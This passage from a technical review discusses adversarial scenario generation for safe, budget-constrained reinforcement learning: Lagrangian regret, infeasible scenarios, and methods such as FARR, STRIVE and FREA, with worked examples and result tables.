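Each experiment had three phases. A random policy collected data, which determined the nominal model and the permitted range around it. The algorithms then trained for 5,000 episodes. Finally, Bossens tested the policies on altered dynamics, averaging over 20 training runs. There were three environments:

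- **Inventory management:** The policy buys and resells stock, and each item bought beyond a purchasing limit adds one unit of cost. The tests change the distribution of demand.
- **Safe Navigation 1:** An agent crosses a five-by-five grid with six cells that each cost 1, on a budget of 3. Test 1A changes how often its moves succeed, and test 1B shifts the outcomes of randomly chosen moves.
- **Safe Navigation 2:** The grid has seven cells that cost 0.1 and four that cost 1, and the budget is only 0.4. Test 2A again changes how often moves succeed. In test 2B half of all moves fail, and each failure takes the agent in the worst direction.

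The results are penalised returns, which are reward minus 500 times the excess cost. Higher is better, and the best score in each row is in bold.

| Test | Learned adversary, Lagrangian | Computed worst case, Lagrangian | Computed worst case, reward | Computed worst case, cost | No adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | −3,058.6 | **31.8** | −3,843.1 | −7,812.0 | −3,977.0 |
| Navigation 1A | **−76.7** | −190.5 | −4,825.8 | −200.0 | −133.6 |
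| Navigation 1B | **−71.9** | −273.9 | −4,751.3 | −735.3 | −123.5 |
| Navigation 2A | −48.1 | −316.8 | −275.7 | **−30.6** | −259.1 |
| Navigation 2B | −1,437.2 | −1,451.0 | −1,825.0 | **−1,259.3** | −1,681.6 |

A policy trained without any constraint did worst on every test.

The three computed worst cases give the fairest comparison, because they differ only in the objective. The Lagrangian did best on inventory and on both tests of Safe Navigation 1, cost did best on both tests of Safe Navigation 2, and reward never came first. On inventory the Lagrangian did far better than the other two, as only its policies avoided heavy penalties. Its slight lead over cost on test 1A meant little, because neither objective produced policies that reached the goal. The cost objective scored −200.0 in every run of that test, presumably because the agent kept within its budget and wandered for all 200 steps.

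The learned adversary was in the top two on every test, but Bossens did not train one on reward alone or on cost alone, so its advantage could come from the gradual training rather than the Lagrangian objective. The results for Safe Navigation 1 suggest this, since training with no adversary beat all three computed worst cases. On inventory, where the computed Lagrangian did very well, the learned version beat no adversary by less than the reported margin of error.

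Bossens suggests that the cost objective did best on Safe Navigation 2 because avoiding the costly cells is harder there than eventually finding the goal. The adversary was also much more limited than in Safe Navigation 1. With 10,000 episodes of data instead of 100, it could move at most about 4 per cent of the probability of any transition, compared with up to 35 per cent. The data came from a grid in which every move succeeded, while half the moves failed in test 2B, so that test was far outside what the adversaries could produce. The learned Lagrangian adversary was also not far behind the cost objective on test 2A, given the spread between runs (−48.1 ± 9.7 against −30.6 ± 8.1).

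The penalised return deserves some caution as a measure. It is close to a Lagrangian with a fixed weight, which Bossens set to the highest value that λ could take in training, so the tests measure something very like what the Lagrangian adversaries attack. But that weight, 500, is so large that one unit of excess cost outweighs everything the agent can gain by reaching the goal, which should favour the cost objective. The penalised return also does not show whether a policy met the budget. On test 2B, no method came close to meeting it. If the agent loses one point per step, as the score of −200 suggests, even the winning policies exceeded the budget by more than two units per episode on average. It is unclear whether any policy could have met the budget under those dynamics.

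### An adversary with a moving target

*Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens and Nitanda, 2025) develops the learned adversary further by updating both the policy and the transition model with mirror descent, which limits how far each update can move them. The two again optimise the same Lagrangian in opposite directions. With exact gradients, the policy's shortfall in its worst-case Lagrangian value shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T steps. When the algorithm estimates values from T samples, the rate slows to 1/T^(1/3).

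These guarantees assume that in every permitted model some policy can meet the constraints with a margin. Bossens and Nitanda consider this reasonable, and it often will be for small changes to the physics. But an adversary that designs layouts would break the assumption if it blocked an exit.

Their analysis also shows that, with one constraint, the number of steps the adversary needs to come within a given distance of the worst case grows roughly in proportion to 1 + λ. In practice, the adversary's objective can also change abruptly when a constraint starts or stops binding. The adversary may then make a large move when the policy can take only small steps, and the policy may never recover. Bossens and Nitanda address this by restarting the policy's step-size schedule whenever the adversary moves any parameter by more than half of its maximum distance from the nominal value.

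They tested the method in three environments and reported significant improvements in penalised return over the alternatives. They also used an unclipped version of the measure, which gives a policy credit for staying below its budget. Their reason is that even extensive testing may miss the worst model, and a policy with some margin below its budget is more likely to be safe in that model.

### No generator trained on Lagrangian regret

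None of these adversaries measures regret, and no published work from 2025 or 2026 seems to train a scenario generator on Lagrangian regret or any other regret that accounts for a cost budget. Several recent methods come close. Mead et al. improve the estimation of regret but define it on reward alone. The traffic generators of Mei et al. and Nie et al. are designed to minimise the driving policy's reward. Xu et al. keep a separate budget but use the worst-case cost.

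*Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) adapts training to a cost budget by changing the budget rather than the scenario. A teacher starts with a generous budget and tightens it as the learner improves. The paper's example is a binary tree in which cost rises from the leftmost leaf to the rightmost. Under the strictest budget, the learner earns a reward only by reaching the leftmost leaf, which it will rarely do by chance. A looser budget at the start lets it earn rewards more often and learn from them.

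The lack of experiments is a little surprising, because the score needs no new algorithm. Bossens proves that ordinary policy-gradient methods can maximise the Lagrangian if they replace the reward at each step, r, with r − λc, where c is the cost at that step. While λ is fixed, the same substitution turns PAIRED's reward regret into Lagrangian regret. The protagonist and the antagonist would both train on r − λc, and the adversary would maximise the difference between their totals.

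## Scenarios in which no policy can meet the budget

The blocked exit is infeasible because its lowest achievable cost, the smallest expected cost that any policy can reach there, is above the budget. In symbols, the lowest achievable cost of scenario θ is

C_min(θ) = min over π of C(π, θ)

and θ is feasible if C_min(θ) ≤ d. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, apply the same test to single states. For each state, they define the smallest expected total cost from that point on, with later costs discounted, and they count the state as safe for a given budget if this number is within it. A scenario includes a start state, so the test carries over directly.

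### What feasibility depends on

In the four-scenario example, C_min is 0 on the clear road, 1 at the shortcut, 1 in the gap and 8 at the blocked exit. All four scenarios would be feasible with a budget of 8, but only the clear road would be feasible with a budget of 0.5.

Whether any policy can meet the budget also depends on whether the budget applies to the mean cost or to every episode. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) considers a budget that no episode may exceed, and defines the smallest such budget under which an action is safe. Suppose that in one episode out of ten a gust of wind pushes a robot into a hazard, at a cost of 5, whatever the policy does. The lowest achievable expected cost is 0.5, so a budget of 1 on the mean is feasible. A budget that applies to every episode has to be at least 5.

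The adversary's range determines whether it can choose infeasible scenarios. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of emergency braking. A car that can slow down by at most 5 m/s² needs v²/10 metres to stop from speed v, which is 40 metres from 20 m/s. If the adversary may place an obstacle between 50 and 100 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s, the car can always stop. If the range extends down to 30 metres, or includes ice, some collisions are unavoidable. Widening the range doesn't change the feasibility of the scenarios already in it, but it makes the policy's task harder because one policy has to handle them all. *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape* (2021) points out that when the set of possible dynamics is too broad, there may be no policy that satisfies the constraint in the worst case, unless the constraint is trivial.

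### Scenarios that are infeasible only together

A set of scenarios can be jointly infeasible even when each one is feasible alone. In the example below, a road forks, with a hazard on one side. The budget is 1, and each option is again written as (reward, cost).

| Scenario | Go left | Go right | Lowest achievable cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard on the left | (10, 4) | (10, 0) | 0 |
| Hazard on the right | (10, 0) | (10, 4) | 0 |

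A policy that can see the hazard has a cost of 0 in both scenarios. If it cannot see the hazard, a policy has to go left with the same probability p in both, so its expected costs are 4p and 4(1 − p). These add up to 4, so at least one is 2 or more, and the policy cannot meet the budget in both scenarios. This kind of infeasibility cannot arise in *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning*, where the policy knows the scenario's parameters and can behave differently in each scenario. Kitamura and colleagues, by contrast, define a policy as feasible only if its worst-case cost over the whole set of environments is within the budget.

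Which of the two kinds of infeasibility applies depends partly on how the designer describes the problem. If the hazard's side were chosen at random within a single scenario, rather than being one of the parameters that define it, the lowest achievable cost in that scenario would be 2, and the scenario would be infeasible on its own.

A policy may also be able to find out which scenario it is in. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin and Sankur, 2014) introduced a model in which one strategy has to work in several environments without being told which is the real one. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) illustrates the model with a card game. A deck contains two kinds of card, one twice as common as the other, and the player has to guess which is more common. A guess after one draw is right two times out of three, but a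 player who may keep drawing can bring the probability of a correct guess as close to 1 as desired. If the policy could look before choosing a branch at the fork, and looking cost 0.5, its total cost would be 0.5 in both scenarios and the pair would be feasible. If looking cost 3, the pair would remain infeasible.

Bordais and Raskin also prove that the best success rate a strategy can guarantee in every environment equals the best average success rate under the least favourable probabilities for the environments. Their result concerns the probability of success, but the same equality holds for expected cost in the fork. If the hazard is equally likely to be on either side, every policy that can't observe it has an average cost of 2, which is also the lowest worst-case cost that any such policy can reach. This suggests a general test for joint infeasibility. If some mixture of scenarios gives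 every policy an average cost above the budget, the scenarios in that mixture are jointly infeasible, because a policy that met the budget in each of them would also meet it on average.

### How each objective treats infeasible scenarios

| Adversary's score | Blocked exit | The two forks, hazard not visible |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 8, and no training can lower it | At least 2 in one of them |
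| Violation | 7, and no training can lower it | At least 1 in one of them |
| Reward regret, any comparator | Depends on the rewards alone | 0 |
| Reward regret, comparator within the budget | Undefined | 0 |
| Lagrangian regret | 0 if the policy does the best it can there | At least 2λ in one of them |

Adversaries that maximise expected cost or violation select scenarios like the blocked exit. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* gives a driving example in which failure is all or nothing. The adversary picks an extreme snowstorm and a starting speed at which the car is bound to lose its grip. Every policy, including one that does nothing, then has the same worst-case result, and a policy that trains only in such storms never learns to drive in good weather.

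If the comparator policy is allowed to exceed the budget, reward regret doesn't show whether any policy can meet it. If the comparator must stay within the budget, regret is undefined when no such policy exists, as with the blocked exit, so the trainer has to choose a score for those scenarios separately.

Lagrangian regret handles the blocked exit well but the forks badly. It compares the policy with the best behaviour in each scenario separately, which at each fork is to take the clear side. At λ = 2, one of the forks always has a regret of at least 4. The present policy's regret in the narrow gap is also 4, so after any improvement there, the adversary returns to the forks and stays there. The same problem arises in the two T-mazes of Beukman and colleagues. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) splits the average regret on a mixture of scenarios into the policy's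 shortfall against the best single policy for the mixture and a remainder that no policy can remove. When the two forks are equally likely, every policy that can't see the hazard has zero shortfall, so all of its regret is remainder.

### How far infeasible scenarios resemble unsolvable levels

All policies do equally badly in a maze with no path to the goal. Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any maze the policy has never solved.

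An infeasible scenario resembles such a maze if all policies have the same cost in it, as happens when an unavoidable collision costs one unit and ends the episode. Often, though, some policies do less harm than others. In the braking example, suppose the obstacle is 30 metres ahead. A car that doesn't brake hits it at 20 m/s. A car that brakes at full strength from the start hits it at √(20² − 2 × 5 × 30) = 10 m/s, with a quarter of the energy. The policy can learn something useful from this crash if the cost depends on the speed of impact, but not if every collision costs one unit.

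The same is true of the blocked exit if it offers a second, worse option of (1, 10). A policy that takes it earns 1 less than it could and incurs 2 more units of cost, so its Lagrangian regret is 1 + 2λ. At λ = 2 this is 5, more than the 4 in the narrow gap, so the adversary picks the blocked exit. Training there can bring the cost down from 10 to 8. The policy is then still 7 units over the budget, and an adversary that maximises expected cost would keep picking the blocked exit. The adversary that maximises regret switches to another scenario, because the policy's regret at the blocked exit is now zero.

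Lagrangian regret does not always train the policy to minimise harm. Suppose the second option were (6, 9). At λ = 2 it is worth 6 − 18 = −12, while (2, 8) is worth 2 − 16 = −14, so the comparator chooses (6, 9), gaining 4 units of reward for one extra unit of cost. It would choose (2, 8), the less harmful option, only if λ were above 4. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) note in *FAITH* that in infeasible states a multiplier method minimises harm only as the multiplier tends to infinity. Ma, Guan and colleagues, who learn a separate multiplier for each state, show that the multiplier does grow without limit wherever the budget is infeasible.

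Dennis and colleagues proved a guarantee for minimax regret that requires all failures to have similar rewards. That condition fails when harm varies widely across infeasible scenarios. A policy that minimises its worst-case regret may then exceed the budget in a feasible scenario to limit the harm in an infeasible one.

### Scoring only the avoidable cost

The adversary can ignore unavoidable cost without a multiplier if its score is the avoidable cost:

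C(π, θ) − C_min(θ)

In the original table this is 3 in the gap and 0 in the other three scenarios, so the adversary picks the gap.

The score is a form of regret with cost in place of reward. In *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) use it to plan when costs and transition probabilities are uncertain. Planning for the worst-case cost tends to produce overly cautious policies, so they minimise the worst-case avoidable cost instead. They also show how to divide this avoidable cost among the steps of an episode. Each action contributes the expected cost of taking it and acting optimally afterwards, minus the expected cost of acting optimally from that step on. In the braking example, each moment of delay before braking would add to the total, while the part of the crash that was already unavoidable would add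 nothing.

The weakness of avoidable cost is that it ignores reward. If a car could stand still at no cost on the clear road, at the shortcut and in the gap, a policy that always stood still would have an avoidable cost of zero in all three. Training on reward would still give the policy some incentive to move, but the adversary would never pick a scenario because the policy was too cautious there. Rigter and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that any policy that might never reach the goal has an infinite cost. That assumption does not hold for a separate safety cost, and standing still is often the safest option.

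Avoidable cost also counts cost that the budget permits. The fifth scenario in the previous section offered (10, 1) and (9, 0), and with a budget of 1 the first option is the right one. A policy that chooses it has an avoidable cost of 1. One remedy, which nobody seems to have tested, is to count only the cost above the budget or the lowest achievable cost, whichever is higher:

max(0, C(π, θ) − max(d, C_min(θ)))

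This could be called the avoidable violation. It equals the ordinary violation in feasible scenarios and the avoidable cost in infeasible ones.

| Scenario and policy's choice | Violation | Avoidable cost | Avoidable violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road (9, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tempting shortcut (6, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow gap (7, 4) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Blocked exit (2, 8) | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocked exit (1, 10) | 9 | 2 | 2 |
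| Fifth scenario (10, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The avoidable violation still doesn't depend on reward, and neither score resolves joint infeasibility. At the forks, every policy that can't see the hazard has an avoidable cost of at least 2 in one of the scenarios. Both scores also require an estimate of C_min, which is usually unknown.

### Whether to exclude them

The main argument for excluding infeasible scenarios is that they use up training that could go to other scenarios, and may make the policy worse in those scenarios. Ma, Guan and colleagues say that persistently optimising for infeasible start states damages performance, and they apply the constraint only to feasible ones. In *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022) describe a warehouse robot whose adversary puts items out of reach or permanently blocks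 a corridor. They expect a robot trained on such cases to be too cautious in a normal warehouse.

They define a scenario as feasible if a policy can reach a minimum reward in it, and give two conditions, either of which justifies leaving out infeasible scenarios. The first is that the real environment is feasible. The second is that the designer has no preference between behaviours that earn less than the minimum. For example, it may not matter where the warehouse robot goes if there is no path to its shelf.

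Both conditions are harder to satisfy with a cost budget. Real roads have black ice and drivers who run red lights, so deployment will probably include some infeasible scenarios. The designer will usually care how far over budget the policy goes in them, since a crash at 10 m/s is much better than one at 20 m/s. A policy that hasn't trained on such scenarios may behave unpredictably in them. A feasible scenario can also become infeasible partway through an episode. If the policy has already used 20 units of a budget of 25 and every way to finish adds at least 8, it can only limit how far it goes over.

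Some methods therefore use one objective in states where a policy can meet the budget and another in states where none can. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) maximises reward subject to the constraint in feasible states and minimises the size of future violations in infeasible ones. Zhang and colleagues pursue the same two goals but measure harm by its peak during an episode rather than its total. In their method, one network proposes actions to earn reward, and a second, the safety filter, changes them when it predicts a violation. If no action is safe, the filter shifts the proposed action towards the one with the lowest predicted peak harm.

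In the simplest test, a point moves along a line and must stay within 1 unit of the centre, although the reward favours moving outwards. It can accelerate or brake by at most 1 unit. If it starts at position 0.9 with an outward speed of 1, it will reach at least 1.4 however hard it brakes. In 350 of the random test starts, the point could not stay within the limit. The trained system braked immediately from these starts and overshot by 0.15 on average, the same as the optimal controller. A single policy trained with a heavy penalty on harm did equally well there, so the filter was not essential for learning to limit the damage. With a quarter of the usual maximum weight on harm, the filter's average overshoot more than doubled, to 0.33.

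In a second test, a simulated humanoid robot had to stay out of an area representing a person after being pushed. It learned to fall away from the person when it could not keep its balance. It stayed out of the area in 85 per cent of episodes, against 22 per cent for a policy with no safety training. In the episodes where every method failed, the deepest intrusion into the area averaged 0.15 with the filter, 0.17 to 0.18 with simpler filters and 0.25 without safety training, so most of the improvement did not depend on the new method. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that these episodes were infeasible, and they did not measure impact force or injury.

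These experiments show that a policy can learn to limit harm when it cannot prevent it, but they did not include an adversary or compare training with and without infeasible starts. In the first test, random sampling made about one start in twelve infeasible, so the policy trained mostly on scenarios where it could succeed. A trainer who wants a policy to handle both feasible and infeasible scenarios could restrict the adversary to feasible ones and draw a small, fixed share of infeasible ones at random.

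## Keeping the adversary to feasible scenarios

Trainers rarely have a list of feasible scenarios to which they can restrict the adversary. For a few parameters, such as a car's speed and its distance from an obstacle, a short calculation shows whether a scenario is feasible. For layouts and traffic, hand-written limits tend to exclude hard but feasible scenarios or let in impossible ones. Several methods therefore let the adversary propose any scenario and test feasibility separately. They then discard infeasible scenarios, penalise the adversary for choosing them, or change the adversary's objective when the policy is about to run out of safe options.

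### A penalty on the adversary

Lanier and colleagues use a penalty in their method, feasible adversarial robust reinforcement learning (FARR). It has no separate cost. The adversary tries to minimise the policy's reward, and a scenario is feasible if some policy can earn at least a minimum reward r in it. The adversary's score for scenario θ against policy π is:

- −R(π, θ) if the best achievable reward in θ is at least r
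- −K otherwise

K is a constant larger than any reward the policy could earn, so an infeasible scenario scores worse for the adversary than every feasible one, whatever the policy does. Lanier and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of this game is also an equilibrium of the game in which the adversary may only choose feasible scenarios, provided at least one exists. The designer has to choose r, a single number, instead of a separate limit on every parameter.

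In the simplest example, a robot can try to fetch a bowl from one of three cabinets without knowing which holds it. The left cabinet is easy to reach, the middle one is harder, and the right one is locked. The robot loses points if it tries and fails. With no penalty on the adversary, the adversary puts the bowl in the locked cabinet and the robot learns never to try. With r = 1 and K = 500, the adversary chooses the middle cabinet and the robot always tries. This is the right behaviour if the bowl will never be in a locked cabinet in deployment.

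FARR solves the game with a variant of policy space response oracles, a method that builds up a population of policies and a population of scenarios. One round goes as follows.

1. From a table with the score of every policy in every scenario, the solver calculates an equilibrium, which gives each policy and each scenario a probability.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a new policy on the current mixture of scenarios.
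3. The solver adds three new scenarios, which it picks at random.
4. For each new scenario, it trains a separate evaluator policy on that scenario alone. The evaluator's reward is the estimate of the best achievable reward, and it determines whether the penalty applies.
5. The solver fills in the missing entries of the table.

The result is a mixture of policies, and the agent draws one at the start of each episode. Since new scenarios come from random search, the adversary does not learn to build difficult ones. Lanier and colleagues give this as a limitation, and it would matter more for large layouts than for the small parameter sets in their experiments.

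### Lava World and the walking robots

Lava World is a five-by-five grid in which a small platform is surrounded by lava. The adversary places a goal that the agent cannot see. The agent loses 1 point for each step before it reaches the goal, for up to 20 steps. If it enters lava, it loses 15 points and the episode ends, even if the goal is there. A goal counts as feasible if the agent can get a reward of at least −10, so only goals on the platform are feasible.

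The researchers compared FARR with random goals, a reward-minimising adversary and a regret-maximising adversary. Both adversaries used the same solver as FARR, so any difference should come from the objective. The researchers scored each policy by its lowest average reward in any feasible scenario.

The reward-minimising adversary always put the goal in lava. The policy learned to jump straight in, because that loses fewer points than searching the platform for 20 steps. Random goals led to the same behaviour, since most of the possible goals are in lava. The regret-maximising adversary mostly put the goal on the platform, and its policy did better, but FARR's policy had the best worst-case performance.

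The choice of solver also mattered. When all the learners trained continuously, as in PAIRED, neither FARR nor regret stabilized, and the worst-case reward never rose above −9. Both players in a goal-hiding game need to randomize, but these policies kept cycling between nearly deterministic strategies.

The other tests used three simulated robots from the MuJoCo physics engine: HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D. At every step, a random horizontal force pushed the robot's body, and the adversary set the two parameters of the probability distribution from which the force was drawn. Some settings made it practically impossible to earn reward. Lanier and colleagues tried three minimum rewards for each robot, from −1,000 to 1,000 for HalfCheetah and from 200 to 600 for the other two.

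The reward-minimising adversary consistently chose impossible forces, and the policies trained against it failed to learn. FARR's adversary mixed moderate forces with forces near the edge of what was feasible, and the policies trained against it did well at every minimum reward. Random forces and regret each did well in some cases. For example, both were adequate for Hopper at a minimum of 600, and regret was adequate for HalfCheetah at 1,000. Neither method uses the minimum reward to choose training scenarios, so whether those scenarios suit a particular minimum is partly luck.

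The comparison favours FARR in one respect, because the researchers measured the worst reward among feasible scenarios, which is what FARR optimises, and used the same minimum reward as in FARR's training. The comparison does not show that FARR's policies were better on average.

### Why regret fell short

A regret-maximising adversary looks for the scenario where the policy's reward falls furthest short of the best achievable reward, which may not be the scenario where the policy's reward is lowest. In an invented example with two feasible scenarios, the best achievable reward is 100 in the easy one and 20 in the hard one.

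| Policy | Reward, easy scenario | Reward, hard scenario | Largest regret | Lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 18 | 40 | **18** |
| B | 80 | 5 | **20** | 5 |

Minimising the largest regret favours B, although A has the better worst case. Lava World has the same structure on a smaller scale, because even the best policy loses more points reaching a distant goal than a near one.

Regret also did not fully exclude the infeasible goals. When the goal is in lava, a policy that searches the platform for the whole episode loses 20 points, while one that jumps in at once loses about 15. The searching policy therefore has a regret of about 5 in a scenario where it could not have succeeded. This probably explains why lava goals remained in the adversary's mixture.

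Avoidable cost has a similar weakness under a budget. Suppose the budget is 25 and the lowest achievable costs in two feasible scenarios are 24 and 2. One policy has costs of 25 and 20, which meets the budget in both scenarios. Another has costs of 30 and 8. The largest avoidable cost is 18 for the first policy and 6 for the second, so minimising it selects the second policy, which exceeds the budget. Training against an adversary that maximises plain cost over feasible scenarios selects the first policy, because its highest cost is 25 rather than 30. Subtracting unavoidable cost is therefore no substitute for restricting the adversary to feasible scenarios.

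### The penalty with a cost budget

To adapt FARR to a budget, the trainer replaces the minimum reward with a maximum cost. The adversary's score becomes:

- C(π, θ) if C_min(θ) ≤ d
- −K otherwise

where C_min(θ) is again the lowest achievable cost. Costs are never negative, so any K above zero puts every infeasible scenario below every feasible one. No published experiment seems to have tested this version.

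In the four-scenario example, the scores are 0 on the clear road, 1 at the shortcut, 4 in the gap and −K at the blocked exit, so the adversary picks the gap. Once the policy learns the patient option there, its highest cost in any feasible scenario is 1, which equals the budget. The penalty therefore restores the worst-case guarantee for feasible scenarios.

The penalty does not exclude scenarios that are feasible individually but not jointly. Each of the two forks with the hidden hazard passes the test, but no single policy can meet the budget in both, so the adversary would keep choosing them. FARR's own test has the same problem, because an evaluator that trains on one hidden goal can learn where it is, while the main policy has to search.

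The test may also be too lenient if standing still incurs no cost, because every scenario is then feasible. A designer could instead count a scenario as feasible only if a single policy can both keep its cost within d and earn a minimum reward. This would exclude scenarios where the policy can stay safe only by giving up on the task.

### The price of a separate policy for each scenario

FARR trains four policies in each round, three of them only to judge feasibility. On the MuJoCo robots, each policy took 6 or 7 million simulation steps, so the feasibility checks used 18 to 21 million steps per round. An adversary that maximises regret requires the same extra policies, but one that minimises reward does not. To check the results, Lanier and colleagues also had to find out which forces were really feasible, so they trained seven policies for each of 121 settings, or 847 policies per robot.

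With a budget, each evaluator would train only to lower its cost, ignoring reward. The trainer could use fewer evaluators by estimating the lowest achievable cost once per scenario and reusing the estimate throughout training, because that cost does not depend on the current policy, the budget or the multiplier λ. Lagrangian regret, in contrast, needs a new comparator whenever λ changes. The adversary also needs only the feasible scenario where the policy's cost is highest, so the trainer could rank candidates by that cost, check them from the top and stop at the first feasible one. In the four-scenario example this takes two checks, one for the blocked exit and one for the gap.

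An evaluator's expected cost cannot be below the true minimum, so a scenario is feasible if that cost is within the budget. If the cost is above the budget, either the scenario is infeasible or the evaluator may need more training. Apart from errors caused by sampling noise, the method's only mistake is therefore to exclude feasible scenarios that are hard to learn, which are often the ones where the policy most needs practice.

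### Searching for a solution

In driving, searching for one safe path takes much less computation than training a policy. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) introduced STRIVE, which runs such a search before it keeps a scenario. STRIVE represents each vehicle's motion by a short list of numbers that a traffic model can decode into a plausible path. It first adjusts the other vehicles' numbers until one of them hits the car under test. It then holds the other vehicles close to their new paths and adjusts the tested car's numbers, looking for a plausible path that avoids other vehicles and stays on the road. This path must stay safe for 8 seconds, longer than the scenario's 6-second future, so that the car does not escape one crash by driving into another. If the search fails, STRIVE discards the scenario.

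The search found a solution for 82.4 per cent of collisions with a car replaying a recorded path, and for 86.8 per cent of collisions with a rule-based planner. The rate fell to 58.1 per cent when the researchers removed several restraints on how the scenarios were made and let every vehicle attack at once.

STRIVE can accept scenarios that no real driver could handle, because its search has access to every other vehicle's future path. It can also reject solvable ones, since 200 optimisation steps may miss an unusual escape. Even a correct result may not apply to the policy in training. In most head-on and rear-end scenarios, the rule-based planner, which could not change lanes, crashed under every setting the researchers tried, even though those scenarios had solutions.

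Rempe and colleagues used the filtered scenarios to improve the planner by tuning its settings rather than by reinforcement learning. Adding the scenarios to the tuning data cut the planner's collision rate on generated scenarios from 68.6 to 51.4 per cent, but raised it on ordinary traffic from 4.6 to 6.0 per cent. Using a second group of settings for dangerous situations, with a learned switch between the two groups, gave rates of 54.3 per cent on generated scenarios and 4.6 per cent on ordinary traffic. These figures exclude generated scenarios in which the planner would collide under any settings.

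*Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which uses language models to generate collision tests, has a check that takes even less computation. It labels a collision avoidable if, at any sampled moment shortly beforehand, the car had at least 5 metres of space to one side or enough space ahead to stop. The stopping distance is v²/13 + 1.5 metres, or about 32 metres at 20 m/s. By this rule, 40 per cent of the collisions were avoidable with the simulator's built-in driver, and 84 per cent with a learned driving policy in the same set-up. The check is only a rough guide, because it can label a collision avoidable when the car had no time to swerve, or unavoidable when the car could have slowed just enough to let a crossing vehicle pass.

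### Teaching the generator to avoid unsolvable scenarios

A filter discards infeasible scenarios but does not stop the generator from producing them. Mei and colleagues instead use the results of the check to retrain the generator. They count a proposed path for the attacking vehicle as solvable if their rule-based expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85 per cent of its route. They then pair solvable paths with unsolvable ones from the same scene and use direct preference optimisation to train the generator to favour the solvable ones. If no path in a scene is solvable, the generator is trained to favour those that let the expert get further along its route.

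This cut the number of unsolvable paths from 606 to 20. The average minimum time to collision stayed at 0.58 seconds, so the scenarios were about as dangerous as before. The table gives results for driving policies trained on different scenarios. In the first three rows, the trainer drew scenarios at random. CAT is the collision-seeking generator described earlier.

| Training scenarios | Crash rate, ordinary traffic | Crash rate, adversarial traffic | Route completed, ordinary traffic |
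|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified recordings | 18.7% | 40.3% | 73.7% |
| CAT | 16.0% | 35.8% | 75.7% |
| Generator tuned for solvability | 14.8% | 33.3% | 77.8% |
| Same generator, likely failures chosen more often | 11.8% | 31.4% | 79.3% |

The second and third rows come closest to isolating the effect of feasibility on training. The solvable scenarios lowered the crash rate by 1.2 points in ordinary traffic, which is less than the spread between training runs, and by 2.5 points in adversarial traffic. They also brought the crash rate below 16 per cent in 27 per cent fewer steps.

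The expert can fail in solvable scenarios. It brakes for threats from the front or side and accelerates away from threats behind, but it steers only to follow the planned route. If swerving is the only way to avoid a collision, the expert crashes and the path counts as unsolvable. A generator tuned on these results may therefore stop producing scenarios that would teach a policy to swerve.

### Switching the objective during an episode

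An adversary that controls other vehicles can change its behaviour during the episode. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, use this to make the adversary back off before a collision becomes unavoidable. They first estimate the largest feasible region, the set of states from which at least one driving policy could avoid every future violation. For each state s, a network estimates

V(s) = min over driving policies of the highest value of h from s onwards

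where h is 18 if another vehicle is within 0.1 metres and −1 otherwise. The state is in the region if V(s) is at most zero. Running one fixed driving policy would show only where that policy is safe, so Chen and colleagues learn V offline from 300,000 recorded interactions. These come from two different drivers in normal traffic and from one of them under attack. The training loss penalises estimates that are too high more than estimates that are too low, which pushes V towards the result of the best recorded action in each state.

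They then train nearby vehicles to cut across the tested car's route. While the car's current and next states are both in the region, the attacking vehicle learns to reach a point on the car's route, where the two may come into conflict. Otherwise it learns to reduce the car's violation. (As printed, the formula would increase the violation instead, so anyone implementing it should check the sign.)

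The table shows the results at junctions in Town05, a map in the CARLA driving simulator, averaged over ten runs. The infeasible ratio is the share of states on collision paths that were outside the learned region. The last column is the distance between the two vehicles when the car first left the region.

| Adversary | Collision rate | Infeasible ratio | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| KING | 76.67% | 65.97% | 7.54 m |
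| No feasibility guidance | 37.5% | 35.56% | 10.57 m |
| Fixed penalty outside the region | 11.25% | 34.92% | 9.13 m |
| FREA | 5.0% | 31.10% | 6.25 m |

FREA made collisions much rarer, but a large share of the states leading up to the remaining collisions were still infeasible. Some infeasibility is inevitable, because every path to a collision ends in a stretch where no driver could avoid it. Even so, the share fell by less than 5 percentage points from the unguided adversary to FREA, but on a second map, Town02, it fell from 51 to 27 per cent. KING is a weaker comparison, because the researchers had to adapt it to a different traffic set-up.

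The fixed-penalty adversary had fewer collisions than the unguided one but almost the same infeasible ratio. Its penalty may have been too small, since it could not exceed 1 unit per step, while reaching the point on the car's route earned 15. FARR's penalty is large enough to make every infeasible scenario score worse than every feasible one, so this experiment provides little evidence about how a penalty of that size would compare with a switched objective.

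The region that guided FREA's training also determined its infeasible ratio, so errors in the region affect both. Chen and colleagues report that the region was unstable across hyperparameters, which they attribute to limited data. They chose the values of h so that the average estimate was close to zero, and compared two versions of the region by inspecting examples. They did not check the region against states known to be feasible or infeasible.

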